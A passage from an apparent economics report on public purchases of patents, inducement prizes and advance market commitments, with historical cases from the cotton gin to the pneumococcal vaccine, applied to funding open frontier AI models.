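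North Carolina and Tennessee later bought the rights on different terms, agreeing to tax cotton gins and pass the proceeds to Whitney. This tied his reward to how much people used the invention, as in Kremer's fallback for industries with too few bidders. But users still had to pay for each machine, so this would have removed less of the deadweight loss than a purchase funded by general taxation.

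South Carolina's purchase may have done little to spread the cotton gin, since people were already building copies without paying. A patent that juries will not uphold also has little private value, so bidders in an auction would probably have offered little for this one. Even at double the auction price, the government's offer could have been far below the gin's social value.

### Federal Telegraph's radio patents

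On 15 May 1918 the US Navy paid $1.6 million for the patents and radio stations of the Federal Telegraph Company of Palo Alto, California. Federal made arc transmitters, which produced a continuous radio wave and could reach other continents, and the Navy had been buying them since 1913. In April 1918 Federal's New York sales representative introduced a naval officer, George Sweet, to a lawyer for Marconi, the British company that dominated commercial radio. By Sweet's account, the lawyer said Marconi was about to buy Federal's patents and mentioned a price of $1.6 million. Sweet went straight to Washington and urged Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, to offer at least as much (Aitken 1985, *The Continuous Wave*).

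The Navy could already use the patented technology, but it bought the patents to stop Marconi from getting them. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, also wanted the government to own all American radio, and the stations brought that closer.

Daniels thought the price reasonable because Marconi was apparently willing to pay the same. In effect, the Navy estimated private value from a single bid and added no markup. But it heard about that bid from people who wanted to sell. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Patent Situation*, calls the report of Marconi's interest unconfirmed and says Federal's representatives presented their warning as a patriotic duty. Marconi's interest was probably real, since Aitken notes that San Francisco newspapers had been reporting a deal since December 1917, but the $1.6 million figure is less certain.

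Federal paid a $480,000 commission to a firm that its president, Washington Dodge, controlled without some of his fellow directors knowing. His associates in the firm included the sales representative who had introduced Sweet to Marconi's lawyer. Only about $1 million of the price reached Federal's treasury. The government tried and failed to recover some of the rest, and no one was indicted.

An auction like Kremer's would have suited the Navy badly. Marconi, the company the Navy wanted to exclude, was the most eager bidder and might have won the patents if the draw had sent them to the highest bidder.

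The purchase kept one technology from Marconi, but in 1919 the company tried to buy 24 Alexanderson alternators, a different kind of continuous-wave transmitter, from General Electric for $3,048,000. It later offered a further $1 million towards development costs. Naval officers appealed to the patriotism of General Electric's directors instead of buying this technology too, and the directors broke off the talks (Howeth, 1963, *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*). General Electric then bought the British stake in Marconi's American subsidiary and formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to take over the subsidiary's business.

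With Marconi out of the American market, the Navy had little reason to keep Federal's patents. In March 1921 it returned them for free, keeping only a licence. Federal needed to prove that it owned the patents in order to carry out a $13 million contract for radio stations in China. The arc technology was also ageing. In a January 1920 letter, the Navy described vacuum-tube transmitters as far more desirable than arcs in most respects, although a small tube set still cost $1,000 a year to maintain, compared with $100 for an arc.

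The effort to keep radio out of British control left one American company, RCA, in control of much of it. By early 1921 RCA owned or had licences to more than 2,000 patents, and the Navy could no longer buy modern equipment through ordinary competitive bidding. Navy officials increasingly distrusted the company they had helped to create.

Daniels fared worse in Congress. In hearings that began in December 1918, a congressman accused him of using public money to buy radio systems after a committee had refused to support such purchases (Howeth, 1963, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*). The committee unanimously shelved his bill for a government monopoly in January 1919.

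### Power Jets

Power Jets was a British company formed in 1936 to develop Frank Whittle's jet engines. By the time the state bought it in 1944, several private firms were also developing jet engines under government contracts, in facilities the government had largely supplied. Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, told Whittle in October 1943 that he intended to nationalise only Power Jets.

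In December, Cripps told the directors that the Treasury would not pay more than £100,000. The company reluctantly accepted £135,000 after the ministry refused arbitration, according to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline on a website about Whittle. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, gives the final sum as £135,563 10s. In April 1944, Dr Morgan, an MP, told the House of Commons that many of the smaller shareholders considered the terms unfair. Cripps replied that he had negotiated them with the directors and that shareholders would be able to vote on them, according to Hansard (1944), the official record of Parliament.

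Cripps justified the purchase, also in Hansard, by saying that the country needed a permanent government-owned research centre for gas turbines, the family of engines that includes the jet. The purchase was also part of a larger policy. Nahum's (2002) doctoral thesis on the British aircraft industry discusses the Whittle jet alongside the plans Cripps's ministry made for the industry after the war.

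The state kept the company and shared its research with selected manufacturers, a form of public custody. Hansard records Cripps's promise that private firms working on gas turbines would have access to the centre's results. After the war, Power Jets joined the turbine division of the Royal Aircraft Establishment in a new body, the National Gas Turbine Establishment, and the company stopped operating in 1948, according to the Science Museum Group's *Power Jets (Research and Development) Limited*.

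Whether £135,563 was a fair price depends on when the company is valued. By 1944 almost every engine maker had its own designs, and Grace's Guide says that Power Jets could no longer earn a realistic income. But according to the Whittle timeline, competitors with contracts had been given the company's patents and know-how. If so, wartime policy had helped to reduce the value of the company that the government then bought. An auction in 1944 would not have corrected this, because bidders would have taken the same competitors into account. But public money had paid for much of the work, so the shareholders had a weaker claim to its full value than if they had financed it all themselves.

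### Powers that governments already have

A government can also use a patented invention without buying the patent. During the First World War, almost any modern radio set built for the US Navy would have infringed someone's patent. In July 1918 Congress provided that when the government, or a manufacturer working for it, used a patented invention without permission, the owner's remedy was to sue the government for compensation.

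After the war an official board tried to work out what the government owed for the use of radio patents. Seven firms claimed a total of $14.86 million, and another 17 asked for money without naming a sum. Marconi listed 350 patents that it thought the government had infringed, but cut the list to four once it understood how the board would assess them. After examining 1,400 contracts, the board recommended awards of $2.87 million, about 7 percent of what the government had paid for the equipment. Congress did not approve the awards because it thought the Court of Claims should handle such matters. Owners eventually settled nearly all their claims there.

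The United States also has a Patent Compensation Board for atomic inventions of military value, which Kremer mentions as a modern example of a reward. He gives no figures for its awards, so the example does not show whether inventors received a fair price.

*Public Patent Powers*, a survey of US legislation, identifies 113 conditions in 68 laws that expressly allow the executive branch to make decisions about patents. These let agencies obtain licences or whole patents for the government, license other firms, or regulate how owners use their rights. Congress has tended to grant such powers where public money paid for the invention, where the government needs the technology, where health or safety is at stake, or where a patent gives its owner market power. Several of these circumstances could apply to frontier AI, but power over patents would not by itself give the government access to trade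 secrets.

Agencies have used many of these powers, but they have repeatedly refused to issue compulsory licences for drugs developed with federal money. The best-known case is Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles discovered with support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Defense. In 2022 its average wholesale price in the United States was $130 a capsule, more than six times the price in Japan. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, spent more than $7.8 billion on the drug in five years. The FDA has approved generic versions, but patents keep them off the market.

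The Bayh-Dole Act, which sets the default rules for patents on federally funded inventions, would let the government license other manufacturers to make Xtandi. Legislators and scholars have asked the government to do so, but agencies have so far refused. When the Biden administration proposed guidance in December 2023 saying that the government could issue such licences in response to high prices, the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board called the plan an attempt to "steal" patents.

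In the case of the wartime radio board, the government needed equipment for itself, whereas in the Xtandi dispute it would have overridden a patent to lower the price for the public. Owners might resist a voluntary buyout less, because they could refuse the offer. But the government would have to pay the whole purchase price, while a compulsory licence normally requires only a fee from those who use it.

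### Were inventors underpaid?

None of these prices came with a reliable estimate of what the invention was worth. The table compares each payment with the most useful figure available.

| Invention | Payment | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton gin (South Carolina) | $50,000 | Millions of dollars in surplus |
| Daguerreotype | 10,000 francs a year for life | 200,000 francs, the sum first requested |
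| Federal's patents and stations | $1.6 million | $1.6 million, Marconi's reported offer |
| Wartime radio patents | $2.87 million recommended | $14.86 million claimed by seven firms |
| Power Jets | £135,563 | £100,000, the Treasury's earlier limit |

Only the figure for the cotton gin is an estimate of social value, and by that measure South Carolina clearly underpaid Whitney. Most of the other payments are compared with sums that one side had a reason to exaggerate or keep low. Daguerre probably received more than any private buyer would have paid, since none had come forward, but less than photography was worth to the world. Kremer's markup is meant to produce a payment between private and social value, but Daguerre's came from lobbying.

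The Navy's purchase of Federal's patents is the most likely case of overpayment. The Navy bought more than it needed for its own use and returned the patents less than three years later. But it kept the stations, and officials who feared British control of radio might have thought delaying Marconi was worth the money.

Bargaining power seems to have mattered as much as the quality of the invention. Daguerre and Federal could both point to a foreign buyer, and both governments acted quickly. Whitney was close to bankruptcy and depended on courts that would not enforce his patent. Power Jets faced a government that controlled the contracts in its industry. An AI laboratory might also be able to warn that a foreign government would pay more, or it might depend on the buyer for contracts and permission to operate.

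These cases are too few and unusual to show how often public purchases succeed. Khan argues that advocates of rewards for inventors tend to rely on selective and often inaccurate history. The daguerreotype and the cotton gin are famous because they were important inventions, so a list of famous inventions makes governments look good at choosing what to buy. Kremer's account of past buyouts omits Federal's arc patents, which were losing their technical lead within a few years of the sale. A fair sample would include more purchases like that one and also offers that governments declined.

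Kremer acknowledges that there is no evidence of what would have happened without the two purchases he describes, but he finds it plausible that free access led more people to use the inventions and that wider use encouraged improvements. His inference is reasonable, and economists have since tested it more directly by comparing patents that became open with similar ones that stayed closed.

Both inventions that governments released were also cheap to put to use, unlike a frontier model. A village blacksmith could build a cotton gin, and a photographer could follow Daguerre's manual using materials already on sale.

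## Prizes and what the sponsor has to know

A prize sponsor has to name a sum and describe the result in advance, unlike the buyer of a finished invention. How well that works depends on what the sponsor knows. In *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, Wright (1983) built the first formal model of the problem, comparing patents, prizes and research contracts when inventors know more than the government.

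### Who knows the cost and who knows the value

A government that funds research by contract has to choose the project and the researcher, so it needs some idea of both the cost and the value of the work. If it offers a prize instead, it needs to know the value but not the cost. If it relies on patents, it needs to know neither, because the inventor decides whether the research is worth the money.

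Suppose a new program for designing chips would be worth $100 million to society and would earn its owner $50 million under a patent. A government that knows the program's value to society can offer a $100 million prize, and any firm that expects to succeed for less will try. A patent would attract only firms that expect costs below $50 million, and the monopoly price would then exclude some users.

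Now suppose that such programs are equally likely to be worth $20 million or $180 million, that only the developers can tell which, and that each costs $80 million to develop. A prize of $100 million, the average value, leads firms to develop both kinds. One of each costs $160 million in total and is worth $200 million, a net gain of $40 million. A patent that earns half the social value would bring in $10 million or $90 million, so firms would develop only the valuable program. Monopoly pricing would waste a quarter of its $180 million value, leaving a net gain of $55 million after development costs. If the government could tell the two programs apart, it would offer a prize only for the valuable one, for a net gain of $100 million.

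Wright's result is that prizes beat patents if the government's information is good enough. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, work through a series of similar cases.

| What the sponsor knows | What works well | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and value | Choosing the best projects and paying on delivery | No one charges a monopoly price |
| Value, with one capable firm | A prize equal to the social value | The firm weighs its cost against the whole benefit |
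| Value, but not which firm is cheapest | Auctioning the contract | The cheapest firm can bid lowest |
| Value, but not which firm is cheapest, when speed matters | A fixed fee plus a prize tailored to each firm | The fee and prize together select the best firm and reward fast work |
| Neither cost nor value | A patent | Firms risk their own money on their own estimates |

Some worthwhile projects fail under all the simple schemes because no single firm knows enough. One firm may have low research costs but think the market is small, while another has good evidence of a large market but high costs. Neither goes ahead, although the first would if it had the second's evidence. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that incentives can be compared only with a particular kind of research in mind.

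Prizes are most attractive when the sponsor can describe a need but does not know who can meet it. CGD, a global development think tank, makes this point in a 2026 article urging donors with AI fortunes to fund prizes. A military buyer can often describe its need because it decides what a weapon is for. A government that wants a better general-purpose AI model finds this harder, since much of the model's value depends on uses that customers have yet to discover.

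### Letting the inventor choose

In *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) propose that the government announce a reward and let each successful inventor either take it and release the invention or turn it down and keep a patent. In their model, a well-chosen optional reward always does better than patents alone, even if the government knows little about the value of particular inventions.

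Suppose three inventions would earn $10 million, $50 million and $90 million under patents, and each is worth twice that to society if anyone can make it. The government offers slightly more than $10 million for each patent. Only the owner of the least profitable invention accepts. The incentive to invent it hardly changes, but the monopoly price disappears and society recovers a deadweight loss of $5 million. The other two owners keep their patents.

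A reward of just over $50 million would also free the second invention and recover another $25 million. But firms would then be willing to spend up to $50 million on inventions worth only $20 million. The best reward balances the extra access against this wasted research spending.

Making the reward compulsory could be better still, because the owner of the most profitable invention could no longer refuse it and charge a monopoly price. But a firm that expected $90 million from a patent might not do the research for $50 million. Whether a compulsory reward is better than an optional one depends on how much inventions vary in value and how strongly research responds to money.

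The model assumes that officials can screen out worthless inventions and that competition brings the price of a released invention down to its cost. It also leaves out the harm done by taxes. Shavell and van Ypersele discuss these issues separately and would prefer to base rewards partly on sales data.

An AI laboratory that declined the reward would usually keep its advance secret rather than patent it. A patent at least publishes the invention, so persuading a laboratory to give up a secret could bring a larger benefit than persuading it to give up a patent. But the laboratories with the most profitable advances would be the most likely to refuse. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to release the most capable AI models, even though every release that replaces a monopoly does some good in the economic model.

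### Two inventions that look alike

The number of users can be a misleading measure of what an invention is worth. Suppose two programs each cost $45 million to develop and nothing to supply, and both face straight-line demand. One is a writing tool slightly better than the free ones, and the other helps engineers find faults in bridges.

| | Writing tool | Bridge program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users if it is free | 10 million | 2 million |
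| Most that any user would pay | $8 | $100 |
| Social value if it is free | $40 million | $100 million |
| Profit at the monopoly price | $20 million | $50 million |
| Buyers at a price of $10 | None | 1.8 million |

The writing tool is worth less than it costs to develop, but a sponsor that sees only the development costs and the number of users would think it was the better investment. Any reward that rises with the number of users and is large enough to pay for the bridge program will pay for the writing tool too. With patents, developers would build only the bridge program, but they would charge $50 for it. Half its potential users would go without it, and society would lose $25 million of its value.

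The sponsor can tell the programs apart at a lower price. At $10, no one buys the writing tool, but 90 percent of the bridge program's users stay. Society loses only $1 million from the reduced use. Sales bring in $18 million, so a payment of $27 million would cover the rest of the development cost.

The general argument comes from Weyl and Tirole (2012), in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*. Their own example contrasts the web browser Netscape Navigator, which many people used but few would have paid much for, with the internet service AOL, which had fewer customers but charged them more. In the simplest version of their model, the inventor's reward depends on

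q^(1 − α) × p^α,

where q is the quantity sold, p is the price, and α is a number the government chooses. If α is 0, only quantity counts, so the inventor gives the product away. If α is ½, the reward depends on revenue, and the inventor charges the monopoly price. With straight-line demand, an α of ¼ leads the inventor to charge half the monopoly price. That reduces the deadweight loss from 25 percent of the product's value to about 6 percent.

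Weyl and Tirole prove that the best α is always below ½, so full monopoly pricing is never optimal. Near the monopoly price, the reward already follows social value closely, so the government learns almost nothing new from a further increase, which still drives away users. The best α is also above 0, provided that offering one fixed sum for every invention would do more harm than good. Adding a small price to a free product deters only people who hardly valued it, so the government gains information with almost no loss to users. More market power is worthwhile when inventions vary widely in quality and when inventors respond strongly to larger rewards.

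On this reasoning, prizes suit medicines better than software or frontier AI. Clinical trials let officials estimate what a drug does for each patient, but the value of a program or an AI advance often becomes clear only when people choose whether to pay for it. For example, many engineers expected AOL to be worth little compared with Netscape because they overlooked how easy AOL was for ordinary people to use.

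Releasing a model's weights would also remove the price that the sponsor could use to estimate its value. A government could let the laboratory sell access for several months and then pay for the release, but the model might no longer be at the frontier by then.

Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, takes the case for markets further, arguing that prices for inventions change as people learn about rival technologies and new uses, while a sponsor fixes a prize in advance. He also argues that the taxes needed to fund prizes would do more damage than the monopoly prices they replaced. Qualcomm, a chip company that earns large sums from licensing patents, supported the research. Spulber objects to prizes that replace patents but accepts that prizes can be useful alongside them.

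### The longitude prize

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. To earn the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree and prove practicable and useful on a voyage. Officials could measure accuracy, but they had to judge for themselves whether a method was practicable.

According to Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, the clockmaker John Harrison solved the longitude problem during the 1750s after decades of experiments. He waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. Some of the people he dealt with at the board running the competition were trying to win the prize themselves. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, says the prize was never paid out. The accounts differ because Parliament, not the board, made the 1773 payment.

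The case is weak evidence that prizes cause inventions. Spain, Venice and Holland had offered large sums for the same discovery without success, and a reliable method would have been valuable to its inventor even without a prize. But inventors who see a sponsor withhold payment, as South Carolina did for a time with Whitney, have less reason to compete for the next prize.

### Farm machinery and the Society of Arts

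Brunt and colleagues have much better evidence from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which awarded money and medals for farm machinery at its annual shows. Between 1839 and 1939 the society received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. It usually announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, often on working farms.

The researchers divided the machinery into twelve categories and compared the prizes offered in each category each year with the number of entries and British patents. From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle, so their timing did not depend on what inventors were doing. Without the rotation, the comparison could have been misleading, because the society might have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already making progress.

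Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7 percent more entries, and each additional medal with 12 percent more. The effect on patents was clear only in the rotation years. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8 percent more patents, and doubling the money with less than 1 percent more. An extra medal was also associated with about 18 percent more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew, which is a sign of quality. That estimate is less certain when the analysis also accounts for prize money.

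Brunt and colleagues found no evidence that inventors had merely switched from one category to another. But some may have timed their patents to coincide with a prize or, because they were about to show their machines in public, patented ones they would otherwise have kept secret.

On average, a cash award covered only about a third of the selling price of one machine. Winners also gained publicity, and they could hold patents on the machines they entered. The study therefore shows what prizes can add to a patent system, but it doesn't show how well they would work without one.

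The Society of Arts in London is a closer test of whether prizes can replace patents, because it refused to reward patented inventions. Khan examined about 2,500 of the awards it made between 1754 and 1850 and found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually chose patents instead. The society advertised almost 6,000 prizes between 1754 and 1782 but paid only about a third of them.

Many of the failures happened because the society lacked information. It offered £10 for marbled paper, then raised the sum to £100 when potential applicants complained that the method was worth far more. Several people applied for a rat-catching prize in 1760, but none would fully describe his methods because the reward was too small to justify giving up a trade secret. In 1795 the society was still offering prizes for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had mechanised spinning.

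The society also had trouble checking results. It paid for a method of making a dye called Turkey red, discovered that the method did not work, and offered the prize again. A second award in 1764 didn't solve the problem. In 1786 Parliament paid £2,500 to two French dyers who already knew the secret.

Khan's other criticisms concern the people who ran the prizes. Landowners made up much of the Society of Arts' membership, and manufacturing and mechanics together received only 16 percent of what it spent on awards up to 1782. Critics accused its committees of favouritism. In *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, a study of nineteenth-century inventions, Khan found that prizes were largely unpredictable and unrelated to commercial success, and that winners tended to come from more privileged backgrounds than patentees. The society eventually concluded that its prizes had done little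 for industry and began lobbying for a stronger patent system.

Inventors kept the most profitable inventions out of the Society of Arts' prize system, much as Shavell and van Ypersele's model predicts. The model also assumes that the sponsor pays only for inventions of some value, but the Society of Arts often rewarded inventions that had none. The agricultural society did better partly because it tested machines before rewarding them. In 1877 it withheld a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of corn because none of the entries worked well enough, then awarded the medal the following year to an improved machine.

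### AI prizes that require open release

Several AI competitions have made publication a condition of winning money. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. In August 2025 DARPA awarded $4 million to Team Atlanta, $3 million to Trail of Bits and $1.5 million to Theori. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, but those systems relied on commercial language models that stayed closed.

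The trading firm XTX Markets set up the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023 with a fund of $10 million. Half is for the first openly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The team Numina won the first of the smaller prizes for progress in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 unseen problems, and a team from the chip company Nvidia won the second in 2025 with 34. Numina had adapted a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already released. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems, but with closed models that did not qualify for the prize.

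In 2024, the ARC Prize offered $600,000 to a team that scored 85 percent on visual puzzles, each requiring a new rule, and published its method. The highest-scoring team, MindsAI, reached 55.5 percent but chose not to publish, so it could not win. That December, OpenAI's closed o3 model scored 87.5 percent on a similar set of hidden puzzles, using far more computing power than the contest allowed.

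In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive put the cost of training the next frontier models at about $1 billion. DARPA's three awards come to less than 1 percent of that, the whole mathematics fund to 1 percent, and the $600,000 ARC prize to 0.06 percent. Prizes of this size can pay for systems built on existing models, but hardly for a new frontier model.

A prize can attract more spending than it pays out. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million X-Prize for suborbital spaceflight. But entrants may hope to profit from their technology afterwards, and a rule requiring open release takes away part of that profit. To attract a leading laboratory, a prize with this rule would have to cover most of what the laboratory could earn by keeping its advance secret.

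A US agency would also need each entrant's written consent to acquire an interest in its intellectual property. Spulber notes that the 2010 law on federal prize competitions requires this. The agency could make consent a condition of entry, but it could not add that condition after seeing the winning model.

### Paying for progress in an open contest

Some contests publish every improvement as soon as it succeeds, and everyone then builds on it. This spreads knowledge quickly but makes it harder to decide whom to pay. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study contests where anyone can enter under as many names as they like and no referee decides who deserves credit.

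In their example, Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it to 14 in two steps of 5 points each. If the leader at the end wins $1,000, someone can copy Alice's work, add 0.01 points and take the whole prize. If the two entrants who contributed most win $600 and $400, Alice can submit her two steps under different names and win both prizes, leaving Carol with nothing. If each improvement earns a $50 bonus, Alice can split one step in two and collect an extra bonus.

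The same trick would have worked in a real contest to speed up a defence against attacks by quantum computers. Zanolini and Le applied the contest's published schedule of $20,000 in prizes to the results from one part of it. In one period, the winner could have used two names to take both first and second prize, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000.

Their solution is to pay for each improvement according to a price curve Φ, which the sponsor fixes in advance. Someone who raises the best score from a to b receives

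Φ(b) − Φ(a).

At $100 a point, Carol earns $400 and Alice $1,000. Alice gets the same amount if she uses several names or divides her work into smaller steps, because the payments for those steps add up to the payment for the whole. The copier earns only $1 and takes nothing from Alice. Abernethy and Frongillo had earlier proposed the rule for machine-learning contests. Zanolini and Le show that, when scores are exact, this is the only kind of rule based on each step's start and end that gives no advantage to splitting or merging steps. The sponsor can stay within budget by setting the curve so that the total payment for going from the starting score to the highest possible one doesn't exceed the budget.

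The way payment rises with performance still affects how prize money is divided. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants had made 91 recorded improvements. A fixed price for each second saved would have given the first ten improvements 85 percent of the money, compared with 43 percent if payment had depended on the percentage each improvement cut from the previous time.

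Scores that vary at random from one run to the next are harder to deal with, because someone can keep submitting a useless change until it gets a lucky result. In one experiment, a change that only renamed a variable passed the test 8 times out of 20. Zanolini and Le prove that, under standard assumptions about the noise, a rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back will also pay something, on average, for useless changes. They suggest charging a fee for each attempt and measuring the improvement again in fresh runs before paying. This removes the expected profit from luck if the people running the tests are honest and the noise is no greater than planned for. But it does not cap the sponsor's total bill, and the prize fund ran out in 35 to 42 percent of their simulated contests.

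The rule also pays nothing extra for an early idea that makes later progress possible. A sponsor could ask entrants to name the work they built on, but entrants could credit second accounts of their own. Fake identities should be a smaller problem for frontier models, because few organisations can train one and a government can check who they are. Copying would still be a problem if each winner had to release its weights, because a competitor could improve the model slightly and enter it as its own.

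### What a prize for a frontier advance could specify

A benchmark score is the easiest target to write into a contract. But once most leading models score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them. Developers can also raise a model's score more than its general ability by training it on similar questions. After o3's result, the ARC Prize organisers introduced a harder set of puzzles in 2025. A prize that takes several years to win may need new tests along the way, which gives the sponsor another chance to change the target.

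Choosing the test after entrants have submitted their models would make it harder to game. Zanolini and Le describe a contest to design circuits for quantum computers in which entrants could change the test inputs by altering a number in their submission. Of 400 accepted changes, 19 had only produced more favourable inputs without improving the circuit. For an AI model, examiners could write new problems after receiving a sealed copy, as setters do for a mathematics Olympiad. They would still be measuring performance and not social value, so two models with the same score could differ as much in value as the writing tool and the bridge program.

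A sponsor could instead pay for efficiency, such as reaching a given level of performance with a tenth of the computing power. Such a target lasts longer than a percentage score, because the computing power required can keep falling. It also rewards new training methods. But a method that saves computing power on a small model may not work on a large one, and testing it at full scale could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

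The contract would also have to ensure that others could use what the winner released. Given the Society of Arts' experience with Turkey red, a cautious sponsor might hold back part of the money until an independent team had trained a smaller model from the published code and instructions. This test would reveal missing steps, though it would not prove that the method worked at full size.

Some important advances would not fit any description written beforehand. The agricultural society let its judges make additional awards for unexpected inventions, and an AI sponsor could do the same. That would bring back the discretion John Stuart Mill objected to in government rewards. He preferred patents because a patent "leaves nothing to anyone's discretion".

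A sponsor can more easily specify a capability that a closed model already has. A government could offer a prize for the first open model to match a named commercial model on newly written tests, at no more than a stated cost per task. Because the commercial model already exists, the sponsor would know that the goal was achievable, and the examiners would have a standard for comparison. But the prize would buy an open version of an existing capability, and by the time someone won it, the laboratory that first developed that capability might have a better model.

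## Advance market commitments and promised purchases

A prize sponsor pays once, when someone delivers the result. Under an advance market commitment, the sponsor pays for each unit that buyers take, so the reward depends on demand for the product as well as on whether it passes a test. The commitment also protects inventors who sell mainly to a government, which might otherwise refuse to pay a reasonable price once the inventors have spent their money.

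### The commitment problem

Suppose a vaccine would cost $400 million to develop and bring into production, and then $2 a dose to make. A group of governments needs 100 million doses, each worth $10 to them. The vaccine is worth developing, because those doses are worth $800 million more than they cost to make. A company that develops it and sells all 100 million doses would break even at $6 a dose.

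Once the company has spent the $400 million, it cannot get the money back by refusing to sell, so any price above $2 is better than no sale. If the governments bargain together and there is no other large customer, they might push the price down to $4. The company would then earn $200 million above its production costs and lose $200 million overall, so if it foresees this, it will not spend the $400 million in the first place.

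Economists call this the hold-up problem. Let v be the value of a dose to the buyer, c the cost of making it, Q the number of doses and I the initial investment. If the company gets a share β of the gain from each sale, it invests only when

β × (v − c) × Q ≥ I.

The project is worthwhile whenever (v − c) × Q ≥ I, so a low β prevents some worthwhile projects. In the example, β is one quarter. South Carolina held up Eli Whitney in much the same way when it bought the rights to his cotton gin and then stopped paying him.

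Large buyers can pay far less than a product is worth. CGD cites an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 a course to the world, while buyers paid $6 to $40. Companies still made the vaccines, partly because governments had signed purchase contracts before the trials ended.

Michael Kremer, who designed the patent auction, later co-wrote *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder 2022), the first formal analysis of such commitments. In its model, a donor bargains on behalf of a poor country with a supplier that has already invested. The remedy is a fund that pays a fixed subsidy for each unit the country buys, until the money runs out.

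A subsidy may not be enough if the price is still open to negotiation. If a fund promises $2 for every dose sold in the example, the total gain from each dose rises from $8 to $10. If the company still gets a quarter of that gain, its receipts per dose rise only from $4 to $4.50. The governments take the rest of the subsidy by cutting what they pay from $4 to $2.50.

The contract therefore has to settle the price, the specification, the quantity and a ceiling on later prices together. If the governments agree to pay $3 a dose and the fund adds $3.50, the company receives $6.50 a dose and recovers $450 million on 100 million doses. The specification protects the fund from paying for a vaccine that does not work. The quantity limits the donors' bill and lets the company plan its factory. A price ceiling of $3 on later doses stops the company from collecting the subsidy and then charging a monopoly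 price.

Making buyers pay part of the price is a further safeguard. A vaccine might meet every condition in the contract and still be awkward to store or need too many injections. If countries have to contribute $3 a dose, they can decline to buy it, and the fund pays nothing.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The first large trial of the idea targeted pneumococcus, a major bacterial cause of pneumonia. Invest in Results' *Saving Lives through Advance Market Commitments* cites a 2008 estimate that pneumonia caused 19 percent of the world's roughly 10 million child deaths each year. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The foundation gave $50 million and the governments gave the rest, according to CGD, and the World Bank held the money in trust.

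Companies bid for ten-year supply contracts with Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for low-income countries. They could charge Gavi and the countries no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund added another $3.50 on the early doses. The donors expected demand to reach 200 million doses a year and gave each company a share of the fund equal to the share of those doses it promised to supply.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year, for example, secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money lasted for about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. Over ten years the company could sell 300 million doses for up to $1,275 million, an average of $4.25 each. The company still bore most of the risk that countries would order less, because the guaranteed purchases were less than half of one year's supply.

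GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, each for 30 million doses a year, and later agreed to supply more. The Serum Institute of India became the third supplier about ten years after the launch. The blog post *Advanced Market Commitments! What Are They Good For?* reports that 160 million doses were distributed in 2016. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020).

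It is much harder to tell how many of these effects of vaccination the commitment caused. Conversable Economist's *The pneumococcal vaccine a success for advance market commitment* (2020) credits it with helping to get three vaccines developed. But a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and by 2009 GSK and Pfizer had almost finished new ones that covered more of the strains common in poor countries. They had developed these largely for customers in rich countries. The commitment may have led them to build more factory capacity, but it came too late to explain most of their research.

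The advance market commitment is more likely to have encouraged the invention of the Serum Institute's vaccine, since most of that vaccine's development came after the commitment was launched. But the company also had support from the Gates Foundation and the health organisation PATH, so the promise of sales was not its only reason to proceed.

Kremer and his co-authors assess the commitment's effect on access by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which had no such commitment. Coverage in Gavi-supported countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that over 67 million fewer infants would have received it if it had spread only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine. This is reasonable evidence that the commitment sped up delivery, but with only two vaccines to compare,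 other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

The programme's apparent value depends heavily on how long countries would have waited for the vaccine without it. The blog post's rough calculation assumes that each country would otherwise have had the vaccine just two years later. On that assumption, only the lives saved by those two years of vaccination can be attributed to the commitment, not all 700,000.

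### Price and supply

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors were paying too much to two profitable companies. It campaigned for a price of $5 for the three doses each child needs, which cost $10.50 at the programme's ceiling of $3.50 a dose. Donald Light, a sociologist who studies the drug industry, objected that much of the money would raise profits on vaccines that already existed. The Serum Institute later agreed to supply Gavi at $2 a dose, which suggests that an efficient producer can sell the vaccine for well below the original ceiling.

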